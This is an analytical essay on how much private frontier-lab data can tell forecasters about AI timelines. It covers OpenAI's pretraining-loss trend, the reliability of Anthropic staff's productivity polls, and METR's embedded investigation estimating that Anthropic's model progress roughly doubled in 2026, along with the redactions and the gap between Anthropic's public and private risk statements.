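This is an unusually direct admission about what private data can do. Pachocki presumably has as good a view of OpenAI's experiments as anyone, and the company had a suitable test in place, having given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. Yet he describes watching solutions arrive one after another in a Slack thread as "deeply surreal". Even an employee who knew the whole loss curve in advance would not have known when a model would produce the Navier–Stokes result.

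It is also uncertain how much of the mathematical progress came from the lower loss. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of events but points out that everything about the models was improving at once, so loss and mathematical ability would have improved together anyway. The chart's 13 models, all from one company, are too few to separate the causes.

Pachocki himself lists four limitations of loss as a measure. Labs use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to a task anyone cares about, and it leaves out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low loss can go, either.

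Microsoft found a way around the first problem. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company had tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, with permission, and got 0.819, similar to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies also use the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Labs with different tokenizers could measure loss per byte of text instead of per token, as Suleyman suggested, but they would still need to share a test set.

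The second limit is that loss is measured at a distance from real tasks, so it can fail to reflect how useful a model is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text with a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Google DeepMind researchers, as reported by PYMNTS, made the milder point that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

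The omission of later training is more serious for forecasting. Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss at all. Thezvi observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated during that period on three of its four measures of capability, at about the time that reasoning models arrived and labs began to use more reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist estimates in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's combined benchmark index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. An insider who followed only the loss would have missed the most important change in those three years.

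The size of an improvement is unclear when the floor is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but 17% if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models get close to the floor, and each small gain to correspond to a larger increase in intelligence.

### The steep fall in 2026

The trend in OpenAI's chart steepens sharply in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the chart for METR. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

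Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute that succeeded, and less to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. This would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods, since a bigger run with unchanged methods should land on the old scaling curve.

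*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum commenter gw, offers a less dramatic explanation that is consistent with Pachocki's. Gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend. With a working method, OpenAI could then have applied the accumulated research and used compute it already had to train several larger models in quick succession. Gw does not claim to be certain of this, but treats it as the default hypothesis unless another explains the evidence better.

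If gw is right, part of the steep fall is catching up, and it should slow down when the backlog runs out. The time from a model at 0.76 to Pachocki's next window depends heavily on this:

| Pace of progress | Yearly fall in loss | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2022–2025 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | about 0.06 | 1 year | 1.3 years |
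| As since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |

OpenAI's staff can make an informed choice of row because they know how much compute the next run will use and the loss predicted for it from small runs. Thezvi mentions a further gap on the chart between GPT-6.2 and an internal model, so the fall continued past the newest public model. METR left the internal model out of its fit.

The chart could also be misleading. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. The choice of text could matter too. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers adjust, and a model trained on more code should get better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving equally at everything else.

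Another concern thezvi passes on is that OpenAI may not have corrected for changing its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary, splits code into fewer and longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even for an equally good model. This could make the improvement in the early years look smaller than it was, but it could not easily explain a sharp fall in loss in 2026, long after the change.

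Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) shows Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But practical usefulness has not obviously kept up. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines OpenAI's data on the length of real internal tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons would predict. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways.

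### The Orion episode

Two years earlier, by contrast, a large model disappointed OpenAI's staff. In November 2024, The Intrinsic Perspective collected press reports about Orion, an unreleased model that many expected to become GPT-5. Employees who tested it reportedly found a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One said it was better at language but might not beat earlier models at tasks such as coding. At about the same time, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

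OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. As thezvi notes, GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, in loss figures published that year. Orion was therefore well ahead of its time at predicting text, particularly code, which is what the test set contains. Staff were disappointed with Orion even though its loss had improved considerably. They may have been comparing it with models that had more or better reinforcement learning, or may have expected too much from a given fall in loss.

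The leaks about Orion were probably accurate, but The Intrinsic Perspective drew the wrong conclusion from them. It suggested that AI was stalling below the level of human experts, and predicted that giving models time to reason would matter far less than people thought. Reasoning models then produced much of the following year's progress. OpenAI's researchers knew about both the disappointing pretraining run and the work on reasoning, while most outsiders had heard more about the pretraining run. Readers who lengthened their timelines because of the Orion reports were relying on real inside information about only part of OpenAI's work.

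### One model ahead

A lab that has finished its small training runs can forecast the loss of its next pretrained model before paying for most of the training. It can often also predict scores on benchmarks where earlier models already have some success. This lets employees notice a change in the pace of progress a few months before outsiders do, especially if the forecast for the next model differs greatly from the public trend.

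The advantage shrinks quickly beyond the next model. A fitted curve applies to one training method, and a lab does not yet know which methods it will use two or three models later. A new method could shift the whole curve, or it could look promising in small runs and fail in a large one.

Pachocki thinks that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Scaling curves don't help with this forecast. He bases it on an analogy with mathematics, where the change was sudden and surprised him, though he acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments. Many outsiders could make the same argument, but he has seen the mathematical results at first hand and knows what AI has contributed to recent model designs.

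Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a lab could reach the most important threshold for timelines without lowering its pretraining loss.

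## Researchers' own experience of AI speeding up their work

Lab employees also learn about progress from their own work. If the newest model lets a researcher finish in an afternoon what used to take a week, this could be an early sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that a shortage of compute or difficulty fitting AI into existing work could limit the speedup.

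Researchers' reports of AI speeding up their work would be very strong evidence for short timelines if they were literally true. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as making every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thinks this is very unlikely, but would radically shorten their timelines if they came to believe it.

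### From a faster task to a faster company

An employee who claims to work 12 times as fast may only mean that some tasks now take a twelfth of the time. That is different from producing 12 times as much in a week, which is also different from the company improving its models 12 times as fast.

Imagine a researcher with a 40-hour week. She spends 24 hours, or 60% of her time, on tasks like writing code, where AI makes her 12 times as fast. It makes no difference to the other 16 hours, which go on meetings, reading and deciding what to try next. The 24 hours shrink to 2, so she does her old week's work in 18 hours, and 40/18 is about 2.2. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is:

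1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 12, her overall speedup is 1 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 2.2. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 2.5, because she would still have the 16 hours of work that AI doesn't speed up.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if those tasks go 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
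| 80% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |

In the top row, raising the speedup from 6 to 12 times on the same tasks increases the researcher's output by only 11%. If AI instead began to help with 80% of her work, still at 6 times the speed, her output would rise by half. A forecaster can therefore learn more from which tasks AI can now help with than from how fast it does the tasks it could already do.

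The formula assumes she keeps doing the same mix of work. Since code now takes less time to write, she would probably use some of the time she saved to write more of it, and her gain could exceed 2.2 if the extra code were useful.

A company also needs compute to run experiments, and speeding up its researchers doesn't give it more. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which multiplies the researchers' speed-up, raised to the power 0.55, by the growth in compute, raised to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, the researcher's gain of 2.2 would make the company's research about 1.5 times as fast. The same person could therefore honestly report 12, 2.2 or 1.5, depending on the question.

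### What Anthropic's staff have reported

The productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report from AI have risen quickly. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the test results published with the model in November 2025), a survey of fewer than 20 heavy users found a median gain of about 2 times and a mean above 3. Kwa gives a median of 4 times for Anthropic's own survey of March 2026, and the system card for Mythos Preview, published the next month, drew on a Slack poll of 130 people. By October, according to The Indian Express, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

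The October figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and news outlets disagree on what it measures. The Indian Express refers to productivity, while Infobae says staff could work up to 12 times faster. People answering a quick poll can easily confuse the two as well. METR called the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as speeding up the whole company.

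Greenblatt's rule gives another reason to doubt that researchers literally produce 12 times as much. If they did, the company's research should be almost four times as fast even with no extra compute, but METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. The same problem arose in the spring, when a true fourfold gain would have more than doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a doubling. According to the Redwood post, Anthropic also said that it took the fourfold figure seriously. Both statements could be true if staff were describing their speed on particular tasks.

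METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the labs, between February and April to test how much the wording of the question matters. When METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, the median answer was 3 times. It also asked how much more valuable their work had become, for example through the number of copies of themselves without AI that their team would need to hire to replace them. The medians for these questions were between 1.4 and 2.

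AI changes which tasks people do, and this probably explains much of the gap. A researcher might ask an AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. The speed-up on that task is huge, but she would never have built the dashboard without AI, and it may hardly benefit her project. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff also count such tasks when they estimate their gains.

METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and knew too little about another two. The seventh seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive quantity of work, though METR doubted that the value had grown as much. Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice, so their gains could still be larger.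 But tenfold claims often did not hold up when METR checked them, and nobody outside Anthropic can examine the people behind the average of 12 as closely.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking they were more realistic because they knew about its earlier research on how badly people judge these gains, but they may have overcorrected.

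### The 2025 trial and its follow-ups

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many of them had little experience with AI tools, and Platformer notes that such studies lag far behind the technology. Kwa thinks inexperience also partly explains why the developers misjudged their speed, and Anthropic's staff must have plenty of practice. Even so, METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same people on the same measure. We can't tell whether lab employees judge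 their own speed better in late 2026, because nobody has published a test.

Developers who thought they had needed 80% of the usual time had really needed 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the polled speedup of 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8. If the true gain in output at Anthropic is nearer 2 or 3, most of the difference must come from something other than this kind of misjudgement, such as people reporting their speed on the tasks that suit AI best.

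METR ran a second trial in late 2025 but had trouble completing it properly. By then, developers relied on AI so much that they did not want to work without it (Bowley 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). Some kept tasks out of the trial because they expected AI to speed them up, so the remaining tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. Many also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to interpret the time spent on any one task. METR (2026) responded by changing its methods and exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave. Bowley reports that METR believes AI's effect on coding productivity is improving but can no longer measure it reliably with the old design.

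Kwa sees the developers' refusal to work without AI as a sign of a real speed-up. In METR's survey, the median person said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools that month, which also suggests a substantial benefit. METR considers these answers weak evidence, partly because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. Still, it is fairly clear that AI's effect on developers' speed has improved since early 2025, though it is unclear by how much.

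### A survey that pushed answers down

Employees do not always have reason to exaggerate. In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees for a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model already did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that Anthropic could no longer use those tests to rule out that it was close. The company therefore asked the employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

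METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance of replacing junior researchers by the summer would have given the same answer as someone who saw no chance. The survey's title and introduction also told staff that it would help decide whether the model needed stricter safety measures, and METR thought this could encourage them to make the model look less capable.

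Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the 11 whose answers suggested little risk. It concluded that the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five never directly answered the question after being contacted. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different, but METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

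METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them. It also agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use, not on the survey, which it did not think could support the conclusion.

METR also objected that progress might speed up enormously even if AI didn't fully automate research, since AI could take over all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Staff could truthfully answer that the model can't replace a junior colleague even if it already makes that colleague much faster.

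Anthropic was also cautious in its August risk report, where it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In the same year, Anthropic's employees reported gains of 4 to 12 times in polls about their own work, while the company's statements about risk stayed below 2, though the two kinds of figure measure different things.

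### Counting code and research tasks

Labs can count what their AI does instead of relying on people's impressions. Tom's Hardware reports that by mid-2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in earlier years. It adds that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

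To estimate the true gain, Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. In the standard economic model he uses, the researcher's output then grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output, which by Greenblatt's rule means research goes about 1.8 times as fast. The result hardly changes when Kwa varies how easily code can substitute for other work. But the bottleneck formula assumes the extreme case, in which researchers need code and everything else in fixed proportions. Kwa rules this out because the amount of code could then have at most doubled.

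This calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines per task with AI, 1.8 times as many by Kwa's central estimate. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same degree, the researcher's gain falls to about 2. Staff may also be producing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with him. He doesn't count AI's help with work other than coding, which would raise the figure.

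Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, it put this share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. If the measure is sound, this change matters more than another doubling of coding speed, because it suggests that AI is spreading to parts of the work that used to slow down the rest. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year. But the trend is short, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The time people spend on supervision also limits the speedup. If a person has to spend an hour checking a task they could have done in six hours, AI can't make that task more than six times faster.

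OpenAI's milestone has the same limitation. In September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. To estimate the time saved, outsiders would need to know how long those interventions took. A researcher saves most of the day if the agent only needs a quick answer, but may save nothing if they have to find a subtle error.

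### What a researcher is able to notice

Lab staff are well placed to describe which parts of their work they have handed over to AI and where it still fails. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and note that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering. Lab researchers see the other stages every day. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic described AI's help as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Staff told METR in the autumn that AI still sped up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. These reports are less striking than a speedup multiplier, but they help outsiders choose a row in the table above.

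Employees can also compare a new model with the one they used last month. It is much harder for them to compare it with having no AI, because many have not worked that way for a year or more and their projects have changed since. An engineer also may not know whether finishing code sooner means the next model arrives sooner, or only that the code waits longer for chips to run on. Even Sam McCandlish, who sees much more of Anthropic than most of its staff, wrote in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

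METR recommends that labs ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or researchers who study productivity. It would also like to survey the same people again, so they could compare the gains they forecast with those they later reported. It also suggests asking people how much money they would accept to lose their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them. A lab could learn a lot from trying this on its own staff, but it would have to accept slower work from some of its researchers for that month.

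## What outsiders found when a lab opened its private data

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine data that normally only its own staff can see. After seeing it, several METR researchers changed their minds about how much AI was speeding up AI research. They had not chosen to work at a frontier lab and owned no Anthropic shares, so their change of mind is harder to attribute to bias than an employee's optimism is. The investigation is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of whether insiders know something important that outsiders don't.

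### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with key employees on a range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones. According to thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores, training records, and data on headcount, on which employees had contributed which advances, and on how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents. METR also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform.

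Anthropic withheld a small number of items. METR also did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It therefore relied on Anthropic's measurements for much of what it knew about those models, although it could look at sample tasks and some of the answers.

Two Anthropic employees helped METR interpret the data. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They met METR often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on its work. This must have prevented many misunderstandings, but it also gave two insiders a lot of influence over how outsiders read the evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis.

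In return for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, state which findings depended on redacted material, and publish its main conclusions freely.

### The estimate and how fragile it is

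METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most staff on the project hold this view, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

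The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so a model gains more from doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

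The interval doesn't cover every choice METR made in its analysis. Lorica reports that when METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 is too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are, which would make the wider comparison misleading.

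Anthropic's index scores show why its unreleased models were so informative. The company calculated that its score rose about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead, but Opus 4.7 scored only 1 point above it.

If Mythos was a single jump and progress then returned to 13.6 points a year, the best model six months later should be 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the pace had doubled instead, it should be 12.6 points above. The results for Models 2, 3 and 4 came from this period, so they weakened the single-jump explanation even though they raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9.

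METR warns that the index could exaggerate progress because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. These are also the easiest tasks to train models on with reinforcement learning, so a model might improve quickly on them but slowly at choosing a research project. METR is less certain how far its estimate applies to broader or vaguer tasks. But it saw evidence that the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so the index could instead understate progress.

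The choice of baseline is another weakness. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than its measured pace, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. That would still be substantial, but it would surprise a forecaster much less.

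AI progress in general was not slow during the baseline period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, from any company, had been growing about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls in the faster period. The objection therefore holds only if Anthropic in particular started slowly, perhaps because it was catching up in some areas. If Anthropic did not start slowly, its pace in 2026 is a second acceleration.

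### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company can improve its models faster without help from AI, for example by hiring more researchers, finding a better training method or buying chips at a faster rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause at Anthropic. The company's training compute kept growing at a steady rate, which would not explain why progress suddenly doubled.

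METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and guesses a share of about 80%, which it considers very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, which would mean AI's share has grown since then.

The share matters because METR's doubling is relative to Anthropic's earlier pace, and not to how fast the company would be working today without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 0.9 of that is extra. AI would be responsible for 80% of the extra, or 0.72, and without it the company would now be moving at 1.18 times the old pace. AI therefore makes current progress 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast. The same calculation for METR's other figures, and for a share of only half, gives:

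| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Speed-up from AI if it causes 80% of the extra | Speed-up from AI if it causes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |

These numbers slightly understate what AI contributes, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the baseline period. METR also says its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. But the staff polls are too weak to settle the matter. The range in the table is wide enough that two people could accept that AI doubled the pace and still disagree about whether it has become very important to AI research.

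For forecasting the next few years, it matters even more whether the acceleration can continue. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments. It found no evidence that any of these would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR is not confident in its conclusion.

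This is probably the investigation's best example of private knowledge that outsiders can't replace. METR had weeks of access to internal data and kept changing its view as it learned more, so someone relying on published papers could easily be wrong about whether compute is about to run short. Even having the data may not be enough, since METR's latest view could change again. The public can't examine that view because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

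### What access changed

METR had not expected to find much acceleration. Improvements to AI usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, and progress has depended heavily on adding compute. Because compute was growing at the same rate as before, METR thought other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce a clear acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

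Greenblatt's forecast may still be right if he meant the speed-up from AI alone, since the low end of METR's range implies that this was about 1.2. METR's central estimate implies that his forecast was too low. He is a specialist who has written extensively about this question, so if he was wrong, it suggests that people without private data can have reasonable arguments and still underestimate the pace.

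But some of the evidence was already public. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. As early as July, Kwa had inferred from Anthropic's published figure for merged code that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, although others at METR disagreed.

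An attentive reader of these documents would therefore have learned much less from METR's headline number than METR's team did from the investigation. To see how much less, suppose that automated AI research requires four more years of progress at Anthropic's old pace:

| Pace that a forecaster assumes | Closest source for it | Wait for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time the old pace | No acceleration | 4 years |
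| 1.2 times | Greenblatt's expectation | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.7 times | System card for Haiku 5.5 | 2 years 4 months |
| 2 times | METR | 2 years |
| 2 times for a year, then 4 times | METR, with further acceleration | 1 year 6 months |

A forecaster who moves from 1.2 to 2 cuts 16 months from their forecast, while one who starts at 1.7 cuts only four. The last row shows why the bottlenecks matter, because someone who already believed in a doubling learns nothing from METR's estimate of the pace but could cut another six months if METR convinced them that the pace will double again.

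Thezvi writes that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines but changed his own only slightly. He thinks a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes no bottleneck appears, which is what METR is least sure about. He also describes progress as several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI development.

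Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, stressed that the acceleration is visible only if you include the internal models. He also said that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. If that is even roughly right, outsiders could underestimate what a lab can do even with a model that outsiders can use.

Two weeks after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models were also improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research. This evidence is useful because METR didn't need a lab's permission to publish it. But outsiders can't learn from testing public models why the models improved, or how much of the work AI did.

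### Anthropic's two August reports

In August, Anthropic published a risk report and kept a fuller version private. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by the public version, which contained a lot of information the company did not have to disclose, provided that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst of it. METR also read both versions of the section on automated research, so it could check that section for such omissions.

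In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

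Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with its central estimate. But a company would also write that if the figure were 1.2, and few readers would have guessed that Anthropic's estimate was almost exactly 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

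The case that the public report understated the acceleration is based on what the private version contained, especially the uncertainty that Anthropic left out of the public one. METR's own doubling does not prove it by itself, because Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would be without AI, and on METR's central figures AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6 even in October.

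The difference also mattered for safety policy. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Based on her reading of the November report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

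Anthropic's error in this case was to be more cautious in public than in private, even though it was preparing to sell shares and people often suspect AI companies of exaggerating their progress to attract investors. But this was a risk report, and a company may want to look safe in a risk report while still wanting to look impressive in a sales pitch.

### The missing evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says it is still weighing the pros and cons.

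His argument is strong when the evidence describes a training method that a rival could copy. It is weaker for facts such as how much of the acceleration came from hiring, which would help outsiders judge METR's 80% but wouldn't help anyone train a model. We can't tell how much of the hidden material is of each kind. We also can't tell how much each of McCandlish's two reasons matters, because a company that cared only about its commercial lead would want to hide many of the same things as one that cared only about safety.

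Thezvi reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the evidence it was allowed to present publicly. This is partly right, since METR found most of its best evidence in the part that Anthropic removed. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR's overall estimate of about 2 is almost the same as the 1.9 from the public index, so the redacted evidence did not lead it to a very different number, though it may have made METR more willing to believe that number or informed its views on causes and bottlenecks.

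METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal for questions this important. That judgement is still more credible than a lab's own account, because METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion and did so about the August report. Thezvi would like Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

Even the full report would cover only one company. Anthropic may use AI in its research more than its rivals do, or may have had more room to catch up. The estimate of 1.4 from the analysis with other developers' models tests how much Anthropic's result depends on the comparison, not how fast those developers are speeding up. Nobody has published an equally detailed outside investigation of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a forecast for the whole industry has to assume either that they resemble Anthropic or that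 the fastest lab matters most.

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to share its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That could clarify whether the company agrees with Cotra about the threshold. It would be a weaker check on METR's estimate, because it would come from Anthropic and draw on much of the same data.

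## Which timeline questions private lab data can settle

After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR was fairly sure that progress had sped up, but much less sure what could slow it down again. Anthropic's records covered the past year because the models already existed and staff had tested them, but nobody has such records for next year's models.

Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change their forecast. One crux for Redwood Research was whether AI had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, and Anthropic is better placed than anyone to answer that. Whether Congress will restrict large training runs is also a crux, but access to a lab's training logs doesn't help answer it. Private lab data can partly answer many other cruxes.

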